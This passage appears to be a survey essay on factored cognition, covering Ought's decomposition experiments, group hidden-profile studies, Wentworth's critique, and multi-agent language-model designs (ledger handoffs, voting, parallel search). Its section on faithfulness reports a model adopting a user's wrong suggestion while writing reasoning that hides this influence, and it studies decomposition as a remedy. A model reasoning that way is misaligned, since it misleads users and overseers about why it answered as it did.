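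Ought describes the problem in terms of probabilities. Let *S* be the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the whole review. In cases like this one,

*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The judge who sees only the quotation is therefore reasonable to consider the claim likely. A more careful judge would make the same mistake unless someone also gave them the right part of the review.

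In eight of the nine cases, judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement was reaching audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. None established that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges could see both the claim and the subclaims and still missed the gap, much as the students and mechanics overlooked missing branches in a fault tree. The second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and there was no quotation stating that something was missing.

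The method also rejected 12 true claims. Ambiguous or indirect evidence was one reason in half of these cases. For example, one review describes a decent woman who suffers a series of small humiliations, including a stranger giving away a plot twist in the book she is reading. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence says so, which makes it hard to convey with a few short quotations. In eight cases, mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and built the arguments also contributed, so the rejections were not always due to the division into steps.

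The same Ought employees wrote the claims and the cases, and they had instructions to choose claims that suited this kind of short argument, so the results might be worse for other claims. Ought also did not test judges who saw all the steps of a case together. That comparison would have distinguished the accuracy judges lost by working separately from the accuracy they lost by not having read the review.

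### Groups whose members know different facts

Dividing information among the members of a group can lead to worse decisions even when they can talk to each other and all know what they are trying to decide. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, problems in which each member's facts favour one option but the group's combined facts favour another.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates this with three people who choose between options A and B. There are seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows all four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that nobody else knows. Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, although the group's combined knowledge favours A by seven to four.

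Talking may not solve the problem, because facts that everyone knows have more chances to come up. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one person has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. On average, the group will mention 2.6 facts for B and only 2.5 for A. A listener who remembers every fact would end up knowing an average of 4.2 facts for A and 4 for B, which is almost a tie.

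Stasser and Titus expected preferences to make the imbalance worse. People remember facts that support the option they already favour, and feel they should argue for it. The researchers tested this with university students who met in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and each of the others had four. In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, each member read a different two of the best candidate's good points, so the group together had all eight.

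When information was divided among the students in a group, the group tended to choose the candidate most members had preferred before the discussion, instead of the best one. Memory tests showed that the discussion tended to preserve members' distorted impressions. The students had no obvious reason to mislead each other, so a common goal was not enough to make them pool the important facts.

Later research largely supports the importance of sharing information. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better under all the conditions it compared. This is partly a correlation, so better teams may also share more for other reasons. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) studied groups of three that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated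 for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed the facts that not everyone knew.

Sharing facts does not guarantee a good decision. In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) found that groups sometimes missed the best option even when nothing went wrong in the group process. They attributed this partly to limits in how individuals handle information. They also concluded that group discussion does harm because members share too little overall, not because they favour facts everyone already knows.

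A tree of questions could avoid some of these problems. A decomposer could ask each person to list everything they know about each candidate, which is nobody's job in an ordinary discussion. People who don't know which candidates are competing also have no favourite to defend. But the decomposer has to think to ask for a complete list. If the decomposer instead asks "Which candidate do your facts favour?", each person will answer honestly, but all the answers may be wrong.

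### When several variables matter at once

Whoever combines the answers also has to understand how they affect each other. Graeme Halford's team tested how many variables people can consider together in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Thirty academics and graduate students looked at bar charts of invented data and had to choose the correct wording for a description of the pattern. They had experience reading this kind of chart.

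The patterns were *interactions*, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 2 points higher than frozen chocolate cake, but fresh carrot cake 5 points higher than frozen carrot cake. The type of cake changes the effect of freshness by 3 points, which is a two-way interaction. If that 3-point difference depends on whether the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way.

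Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the limit. They compared each larger interaction with two smaller ones that required a similar number of bars and a similar amount of text, so the decline was not mainly due to the amount of information on the page.

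Halford's team chose interactions because all the variables have to be considered together, which makes the problem hard to divide. But someone who knows the method can divide even the five-way problem. Each variable has two values, so there are 32 bars. A solver can subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number remains. This takes 31 subtractions, and a different person could do each one without knowing that the numbers refer to cake. The final number gives the size and direction of the interaction, which experienced chart readers could not identify by looking.

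The limit therefore applies to what one person can consider at once, and a good division can get around it, but finding that division is hard. A decomposer who doesn't know the subtraction method may pass five interacting answers to one person and ask for an overall judgement. A team based mostly at the University of Queensland warned in 2005 that overloaded workers may switch to a simplified version of a task and leave out some aspects. In a tree of questions, the people above such a worker might not notice, because the simplified answer looks the same as a complete one.

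### Can people divide problems in general?

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that factored cognition is unpromising because people are bad at dividing intellectual problems. He described his essay as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He mainly criticized the idea of an unlimited tree of human advisers, who each have a little time and can delegate, and compared it to an infinite bureaucracy.

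Wentworth considered the relay's result unsurprising, but he relied more on everyday experience. A product designer and a programmer can work together on an application, but in his experience a designer who can also program does much better. Similarly, a business owner with a lawyer tends to produce a worse contract than a business owner who knows the law. Companies have long had strong financial reasons to solve this problem. If a general method for dividing knowledge work into small, separate parts existed, he argued, somebody would probably be using it.

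He accepted that some tasks can be divided, as assembly lines show, and that 100 people can get more done than one. He asked whether they can still do so when no individual takes on a large part of the thinking. For a problem as difficult as making advanced AI safe, he thought a single sub-problem that people cannot divide without missing a crucial consideration could make the whole approach fail.

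An engineer who agreed with Wentworth gave an example from designing complex devices. Ten people could design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and ended up with overlapping knowledge. A problem with a laser might be easiest to solve by changing the software, which someone who knew only about lasers would not have suggested. The engineer thought that replacing the ten people with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time would have ruined the project. In the search model described earlier, the best design required changes in two blocks at once.

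Critics of Wentworth's argument replied that experiments with untrained people and very short turns show little about what is possible. Ten minutes may not be enough even to understand the problem, and the relay players had not agreed on a method beforehand. Before the relay, one critic predicted that dividing a particularly hard problem into ten-minute turns would make it take more than 50 times as long. Afterward, the same critic said that half-hour turns would have been much more promising. Practice can also change how people handle divided information. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, reports an experiment in which groups tried to solve a crime. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. When important clues were divided among the members, groups that included people who knew each other did best, because they pooled what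 they knew.

Some critics also pointed out that researchers always intended to use much larger trees. If each solver can ask two questions of new solvers, a tree with 100 levels has about 2<sup>100</sup> solvers. Nobody could employ that many people, but the plan was to train models to imitate the results of large trees without running them in full. Ought's researchers were therefore willing to use extremely wasteful methods as long as every step was correct. Wentworth answered that real organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that we would need a specific reason to expect this trend to reverse at enormous sizes.

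Another reply was that a tree made up of copies of one cooperative person or model would avoid the conflicts of interest among employees that economists use to explain many of the inefficiencies of firms. The copies could also be cheap enough to spend most of their effort on checking and coordination, and a working method developed for one copy would be available to all.

Wentworth replied that he had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing. One participant in the discussion supported him with an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The residents trusted each other, but they spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They saved most of this time by letting everyone do as they liked, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The main obstacle had been the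 lack of a quick way to find out how much an activity mattered to one person and how much it would burden the others, rather than the residents' goals.

### What an experiment could settle

The relay cannot settle whether people can divide problems in general, because its failure may have been due to short turns, lack of practice or the problems themselves, and Ought did not vary these separately. Training the players and giving them half an hour would directly test whether the conditions were too harsh.

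The students in the hidden-profile studies had little reason to compete and still failed to bring the relevant facts together, which suggests that shared goals are not enough. This is weaker evidence against a tree in which someone systematically asks for those facts. Better intentions would not fix the problem with the film reviews either, since an honest judge with a misleading quotation will reach the wrong conclusion. Larger cases might help by including more of the review, but only if the person who builds them knows which parts matter.

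Experiments of this kind can neither prove nor refute Wentworth's general claim. If a group fails to divide a problem, a better division may still exist. For example, someone who has never heard of the subtraction method might think that five-way interactions cannot be divided. Successful experiments would not refute the claim, because it requires only one important problem that people cannot divide. Marengo and Dosi's proof that some problems have no useful division doesn't settle the question, because it applies to improving solutions by trial and error, and people can also reason about how the parts fit together.

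Ought mostly chose tests that would be impressive if they succeeded. In one of its hardest examples, a group would have to solve a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook that no member had read, with each member spending at most 15 minutes on the task. A reader normally reaches such a problem after many easier ones, having developed concepts and habits that are hard to put into a short message. Success would be strong evidence for factored cognition, but failure would be weaker evidence against it, because supporters could reasonably answer that the tree was too small.

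A fairer test would give the same kind of solver the same questions with trees of increasing size and measure whether the answers improve. Ought hoped that trees with five levels would be more reliable than those with two, but testing this would have been expensive. With about three subclaims per claim, as in the film experiment, a five-level case would have needed about 150 steps instead of four. With the same number of reviews and judges per step, Ought would have needed about 56,000 ratings for the full cases instead of 1,552.

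## What language models gain and lose by working in separate contexts

Testing divided work costs far less with language models than with people. Anchan and Sen, whose ledger example illustrated the tradeoff between long contexts and handoffs, also ran the task on a small model, gpt-oss-20b. The 40,600 calls took 27 minutes and cost about ten dollars.

A language model tends to make more mistakes as its context fills up. Starting with a fresh context avoids this, but the new context contains only what the handoff includes.

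### Mistakes in a long context

A long context may increase some kinds of mistakes and not others. In a preliminary test, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b arithmetic word problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. They put an instruction at the very top to finish with a line in a fixed format. The irrelevant prose had no measurable effect on the arithmetic, which was wrong in about 5 per cent of cases at every length. But the share of responses without the required line rose from zero to 25.5 per cent, and most of these responses still contained the right number. Similarly, an agent helping a traveller might compare prices correctly but ignore a spending limit the traveller mentioned at the start of a long conversation.

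The ledger is harder because each step can depend on earlier ones. For example, some transactions release an amount that the bank put on hold three to twelve steps before. They include only the hold's reference number, so the model has to find the amount in its context. With fewer than 2,000 tokens in context, the model got 2.7 per cent of steps wrong. With more than 36,000, it got 71 per cent wrong. Some of these errors occurred because the model reached its limit of 512 tokens per step, and some because it calculated a fee from a balance that was already wrong. Excluding both kinds of error, the error rate still rose from about 2 to 60 per cent.

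Length may not be the only cause. Anchan and Sen cite Sinha and colleagues, who found that mistakes already in a model's context make further mistakes more likely. The ledger results combine this effect with that of length.

### When dividing pays

Anchan and Sen model a task as a chain of *L* steps that succeeds only if every step does. The task description takes up *c*<sub>0</sub> tokens and each step adds *k*, so a single agent has *c*<sub>0</sub> + *kt* tokens in context at step *t*. The probability ε that a step fails can rise with the length of the context and fall with the number of tokens available for thinking. If a fresh agent takes over after every *m* steps, it starts with the task description and a summary of *s* tokens.

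The steps' probabilities of success multiply along a chain, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. If a step fails with probability ε, its *loss* is −ln(1 − ε). A step with a 1 per cent chance of failure has a loss of about 0.01, and a task with a total loss of *G* succeeds with probability *e*<sup>−*G*</sup>. The *attention tax* is the extra loss at a step caused by an agent's context being longer than a fresh agent's. The *handoff tax*, *h*, is the loss from having a summary instead of the full history, excluding the effect of the difference in length.

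If accuracy does not depend on length, a single agent never does worse than several agents dividing the work. The loss at each step is the same either way, but dividing the work may add a loss at each handoff. Suppose every step has a loss of 0.01 and every handoff a loss of 0.02. One agent completes a ledger of 50 transactions with probability *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61 per cent. A chain of 50 agents needs 49 handoffs, which raise the total loss from 0.5 to 1.48 and lower the probability to 23 per cent.

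Now suppose the loss on each transaction is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for each token in the context. With the earlier ledger figures (1,000 tokens for the description, 400 per transaction and 300 per summary), a single agent loses 0.009 on the first transaction, and the loss grows by 0.002 with each later one. An agent that handles only one transaction after a handoff loses 0.0105 on it, plus 0.02 for the handoff, or 0.0305 in total.

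For ten transactions, the single agent's losses add up to 0.18. The chain loses 0.009 on the first transaction and 9 × 0.0305 on the rest, or 0.2835 in total, so dividing the task makes things worse. For 50 transactions, the single agent loses 2.90 and the chain only 1.50. The chain overtakes the single agent at 22 transactions. The probabilities of a perfect ledger are:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent for each transaction | New agent for every five |
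|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 16% |

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful here because it incurs the handoff loss, *h*, too often. If the loss per step rises by λ per token and each step adds *k* tokens, an agent in a long task does best to work for about √(2*h*/(λ*k*)) steps before handing over. In this case that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5 steps.

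More generally, dividing a long enough task reduces the total loss if the attention tax that a fresh agent avoids over all its steps is greater than the loss from one handoff. Dividing the task can therefore help even when handing over after every step does not. Suppose a fresh agent avoids a loss of 0.015 on each of its first two steps, and each handoff adds a loss of 0.02. Handing over after every step then increases the loss by 0.005 per handoff, while handing over after every second step reduces it by 0.01 per handoff.

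### The theory tested on real ledgers

Those figures were invented for illustration. To test the theory, Anchan and Sen measured gpt-oss-20b's error rates at different context lengths, and compared its results when it continued from its own history with its results when it started from a note. They used these measurements to predict how often one agent and a chain of agents with five transactions each would succeed, then ran both on the same 100 ledgers at each length. A run counted as a success if every step other than a fee was right and every note passed on the balance unchanged:

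| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain also produced the correct final balance more often than the single agent (64 against 49 per cent for 20 transactions, and 18 against 4 per cent for 50). Both had the same token allowance per transaction, but the chain's notes did not count towards it, so the chain wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent for 20 transactions. For 100, the two wrote almost the same number, because the single agent wrote more at each step as its context grew.

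The test supports the theory's prediction that the chain would do better on long ledgers, but not its prediction of where the advantage begins. Anchan and Sen put that point at ten transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27, but tested no ledgers shorter than 20. They estimated the handoff tax at 0.036, but the data are also compatible with no tax. They settled the details of the analysis after finishing the runs, and they tested only one model.

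A good note also held everything the next agent could need, which is rarely true of real handoffs. Each note had to contain the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions, and no transaction in these ledgers reversed anything more than twelve steps back. When a task is less predictable, the designer of the handoff has to guess which facts will matter later.

The theory leaves out most of what earlier sections described. It assumes a fixed set of steps and covers only how many of them each agent should do, so it cannot show that a different set of steps would have led to a better solution. It represents every handoff by a single number, although some facts are much harder to summarise than others. It assumes that failures at different steps are independent, but in practice they may cluster in the hardest ledgers.

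### Why researchers reached opposite conclusions

The case for a single agent rests on a theorem about information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare an agent that has the full context *C* with one that receives only a message *M* produced from it. If *Y* is the correct answer and *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

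*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

A summary contains no more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal solver with the full context could always write the same summary and answer from that alone, so the extra context cannot make its answer worse.

A real model may be unable to ignore the rest of its context. Tran and Kiela allow for this by describing a damaged context that the model uses imperfectly. Under the theorem, the message can be no better than the original context, but it may be better than the damaged version. According to Anchan and Sen, Tran and Kiela's own experiments confirmed this, because several agents working together outperformed the single agent when much of the context was corrupted.

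Some theorems also favor using several agents. Anchan and Sen discuss one by Tang and colleagues, in which the advantage of several agents grows without limit as a task gets longer. However, the proof lets several agents answer each step independently without counting the extra computation, and it assumes that the single agent doesn't get worse as its context grows. The advantage comes from the extra attempts and has little to do with dividing the task.

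A system by Meyerson and colleagues solved a puzzle of a million steps without a mistake. It gave each step to fresh agents, which voted on the move. The puzzle's position is short, so each handoff could include all of it. The handoffs had to be complete because even a one-in-a-million chance of losing something important at each of a million handoffs would have let the task succeed at most about 37 per cent of the time.

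The sceptics and the optimists mostly studied different situations. Anchan and Sen's theory supports the sceptics when a long context does no harm, and the optimists when it does more harm than the handoffs. The theory also suggests that the number of agents matters little, since a single agent that regularly replaces its history with a summary gets the same benefit and loses the same information.

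### Comparisons with equal budgets

Several agents together usually write more than a single agent does, so they may do better only because they do more reasoning. Tran and Kiela controlled for this by giving each arrangement the same number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model writes as intermediate reasoning. They used questions that require several facts in sequence. In the arrangement most like a single agent, a planner lists the steps, a separate call carries out each one, and a final call combines the results. In another, separate calls solve sub-tasks in parallel.

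With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered an average of 39.0 per cent of questions correctly across four models and two question sets, compared with 37.6 per cent for the sequential arrangement and 34.2 per cent for the parallel one. On the two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, the averages were 32.5, 29.4 and 27.0 per cent respectively. Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which they consider too few for useful reasoning.

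One large exception shows how hard it is to keep budgets equal. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sequential arrangement scored 66.0 on one set of questions and the single agent scored 60.0. But the single agent's visible reasoning often stopped well short of the budget, while the sequential arrangement's several calls together produced more. The gain could therefore have come from dividing the question or from thinking longer.

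The questions in this study were also short. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested tasks in which agents have to use tools and respond to what they find. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four ways of organising several, using models from three companies and the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Across 260 combinations, the results differed enormously by task:

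| Task | Change compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a central coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing, with agents that exchange messages directly | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | −39% to −70%, depending on the arrangement |

These are relative changes. If a single agent solved 30 of 100 tasks, a gain of 80.8 per cent would mean solving about 54, and a loss of 70 per cent would mean solving nine. Financial analysis often consists of questions that agents can research separately. In the planning game, each move depends on the results of earlier ones, and every arrangement of several agents did worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues think this is because coordination uses part of a fixed budget, leaving each agent with less for reasoning.

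They also found that adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already solved more than 45 per cent of the tasks. If this holds generally, dividing work among agents will become less useful as models improve. But their statistical model explains only 37 per cent of the variation in results, so 45 per cent is better treated as a rough guide than as a strict cutoff. The model was more reliable for choosing among arrangements, and correctly predicted the best one for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing.

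### Agents that operate phones

In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit from dividing work even above that level. They tested Minitap's commercial agent, which operates Android phones. Most of the researchers work for Minitap. The system uses five separate agents to plan, keep track of subgoals, read the screen, choose an action and carry it out.

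On 90 tasks in ordinary phone applications, each attempted twice, the full system, which divided five jobs between agents, succeeded 79.4 per cent of the time. When a single agent did all five jobs, with nearly all the other features in place, success fell to 53.3 per cent, a difference of 26.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6). On 62 short tasks, which mostly involve a few actions on one screen, the single agent succeeded more often (78.2 per cent compared with 70.2 per cent), though this could be due to chance. It also cost less on these tasks, at $0.38 each compared with $0.63 for the full system.

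This pattern fits the idea that dividing work helps only when there is enough of it to fill a context. But Favreau and colleagues examined why a simpler single agent failed, and found that long contexts were rarely the obvious cause. Of 105 failures, they attributed ten to the agent losing track of completed steps and none to it mixing up planning notes and action records, one of the problems the division was meant to solve. Misreading the screen accounted for 31 failures and repeating the same unsuccessful action for 20. The benefit may therefore come partly from separate instructions for each job, or from more thinking before each action, because the study did not give both versions the same number of tokens.

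When Favreau and colleagues gave the agent that chooses actions a much smaller model, the success rate fell to 10.0 per cent. Replacing the models for all the other agents made no significant difference. Dividing the task had separated one difficult job from several easy ones, so most of the agents could use a smaller, cheaper model.

### Searching in parallel

In Anthropic's research feature, a lead agent divides a question among sub-agents, which search at the same time in separate contexts and report back. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal test. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The sub-agents could look up different companies, while the single agent worked slowly,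 one search at a time, and failed.

This comparison did not control for the number of tokens used. Anthropic says that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents about 15 times as many. In a separate analysis of a test that requires finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. A large part of the advantage may therefore come from using more tokens. Separate contexts can still help a system make good use of more tokens, because a single agent eventually fills its context window.

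Parallel search can also bring in more considerations. Anthropic argues that separate agents are less likely to be steered by whatever they find first. This works only if their instructions differ in the right way. In early versions, when the lead agent told sub-agents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The final report could have missed entire aspects of the subject even if each sub-agent had done good work. To solve this, Anthropic gave every sub-agent an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries.

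Those boundaries also limit coordination. The sub-agents in this system could not communicate with each other, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked, so if one discovered that the question was based on a mistake, the others would continue. Anthropic considered the design unsuitable for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which at the time included most programming.

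Users may create a similar difficulty, because a person who changes their mind halfway through a task tells only one agent, which then has to pass the change on to all the others. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers derived their rules for organising agents from tasks without a user, and concludes that designers who want several agents to serve one user should have to prove the benefit.

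### Dividing a long document

A long document can be split among several model calls, each with its own context. Anchan and Sen describe an analysis by Xu and colleagues that distinguishes three sources of error in this approach: a model handles its piece less reliably as the piece gets longer, some questions depend on more than one piece, and combining the answers can introduce mistakes. Smaller pieces reduce the first kind of error but make it more likely that related passages are separated.

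Suppose ten calls each read a different 20 pages of a lease. Together they can easily list every deadline. But if page 3 defines "tenant" in a way that makes a clause on page 180 meaningless, no call will read both passages, and neither looks wrong by itself. A model can also divide the document recursively. This keeps every context short, but the summary at each level has to include the definition before a call can compare it with the clause.

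The results depend heavily on who divides the task. Anchan and Sen report a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models had to work out investors' transactions from long tables of prices. An expert divided the task among separate agents for each investor, whose transactions did not depend on those of the others. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered the whole question several times and took the most common answer, and 96.5 with the expert's division. The total cost rose by only 16 per cent, so extra spending is unlikely to explain the improvement.

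Systems that automatically divided the task gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much. The expert knew where the investors' calculations were independent and divided the task there. The search models described earlier assume that somebody has this knowledge. A good division also couldn't make up for a model that failed at the individual steps. GPT-4o, an older model, improved only from 22.1 to 22.6.

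### Facts that only one agent has

The theorem in favour of a single agent assumes that the agent's context already contains all the information. It no longer applies when agents search in different places and find facts that no single context held before. The group benefits only if those facts reach the agent that needs them, and the students in the hidden-profile experiments often failed to pass on what they knew.

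Agents without assigned roles can lose work in a similar way. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents that divide a task among themselves through messages, with no fixed plan. An agent that receives a message can act on it, wait, forward it or discard it. The paper describes failures in which sub-problems got lost, agents repeated each other's work, or the group submitted an answer too early.

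Yang and colleagues record who sent each message, who received it and what happened to it, and look for patterns that indicate trouble. For example, a sub-problem is probably lost if every agent that received it discarded it. They report that detecting and correcting such patterns during the work reduced errors, particularly on difficult tasks with many agents.

The method does not depend on what the messages mean, so it should work for many kinds of task. For the same reason, it can detect an unanswered message but not a fact that no agent mentioned. If one agent learns that late guests can get a door code and never brings it up, the record of messages looks normal.

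### What separate contexts keep out

Sometimes the purpose of a separate context is to withhold information from the model. A model that sees a user's opinion may adopt it, then write a chain of thought that seems to reach the same conclusion independently. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether separate contexts make reasoning more faithful.

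Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they used a model related to Claude 1.3, which is several generations old. The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in three ways. In the first, it used an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote sub-questions and answered them within one context. In the third, it answered each sub-question in a separate context that didn't include the original question. For example, when the question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, one call gave the year The Shins formed and another gave the year Paramore formed. A final call received both years and the original question.

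The researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning and checked how often the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that reasoning. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
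| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Most of the increase in the middle column appears even when the sub-questions share a context, so writing the reasoning as questions and answers seems to account for much of it. The protection against a wrong suggestion appears only with separate contexts, where the call for the sub-question about when The Shins formed does not include the user's preferred answer.

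Working in separate contexts lowered the model's accuracy by 4.2 points under normal conditions. But when given a wrong suggestion, the model was right 72.6 per cent of the time with separate contexts and 64.7 per cent with a chain of thought. The more accurate method therefore depends on how often the original question contains something misleading.

The protection was incomplete because the calls that wrote the sub-questions and gave the final answer still had the suggestion in their context. It also did not cover every kind of bias. The three methods were about equally resistant when the correct answer to all the examples in the prompt was "A". A model that changes its answer when a mistake is inserted into its reasoning is more faithful, but it would also be more vulnerable to a real mistake in a sub-answer.

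The ledger test shows the same vulnerability. Once a note contained a wrong balance, the next agent had no history it could use to correct it, and most later fees were wrong too. Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker with a fresh context might catch more mistakes than a model reviewing its own work, because models asked to reconsider in the same context tend to repeat their errors. They describe this as plausible but untested.

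Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed that their model, like Ought's volunteers, had difficulty writing self-contained questions. It sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. When it got no useful answer, it could repeat the same sub-question instead of adding the missing information.

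## How errors and probabilities combine when parts are reassembled

A wrong balance in one ledger note makes most of the later fees wrong, so even rare mistakes matter in a long task. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, mistakes are independent and one mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 steps, the probability is about 1 in 23,000. Dividing the task creates places to catch a mistake before later steps build on it, but doesn't by itself change these probabilities.

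### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this to complete the million-step puzzle mentioned earlier, the Towers of Hanoi (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). The player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, this takes at least 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In an earlier test by another team, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and then their success rate fell to zero.

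The new system, MAKER, asks fresh agents for each move until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

To finish a task of *s* steps, the system has to get every decision right, so its chance of success is this number to the power of *s*. If each vote is right 99 per cent of the time, the formula gives:

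| Lead required | Wrong decisions | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 100 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 99% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | Over 99.99% | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, and the total number of votes grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. In this example, a lead of four takes an average of 4.1 votes per step, because the first four votes usually agree.

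Voting is practical only because the steps are so small. An agent that made 1,000 moves at a time would produce a flawless answer about once in 23,000 attempts, so getting several matching correct answers would take a very long time. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps given to each agent.

Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. If a model makes the same mistake 60 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of four votes raises the chance of accepting that mistake to 84 per cent. To reduce shared mistakes, MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both suggest that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. In the experiment, about one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than roughly 700 tokens. Long answers were too rare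 to affect the average error rate much. Discarding long or badly formatted answers still reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one step took 18 rounds.

MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle with only GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and a required lead of three votes. However, the researchers had decided what counted as a step and put the strategy for solving the puzzle in every agent's prompt, so the agents had to carry out a plan rather than find one. Meyerson and colleagues make this distinction themselves and acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. Because they knew the correct move at every step, they could measure the model's error rate in advance and choose the lead accordingly, which is much harder for most tasks.

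In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, the researchers had agents propose ways to divide the task and vote on them, and called the results promising. But multiplication has standard methods. On a less familiar problem, the voters might all overlook the same factor, as most of the students given a pruned fault tree did, and requiring a larger majority wouldn't correct the omission.

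### Estimates built from parts

Someone who has no idea how many taxi rides people take in Lisbon each year can estimate the number of taxis, the rides per taxi per day and the working days per year, and multiply the three. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested when this helps. They randomly assigned 280 people either to estimate quantities directly or to estimate parts that combine into the answer. The *error ratio* shows how many times too high or too low an estimate is, so a perfect answer scores 1. The averages were:

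| Quantity | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
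| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

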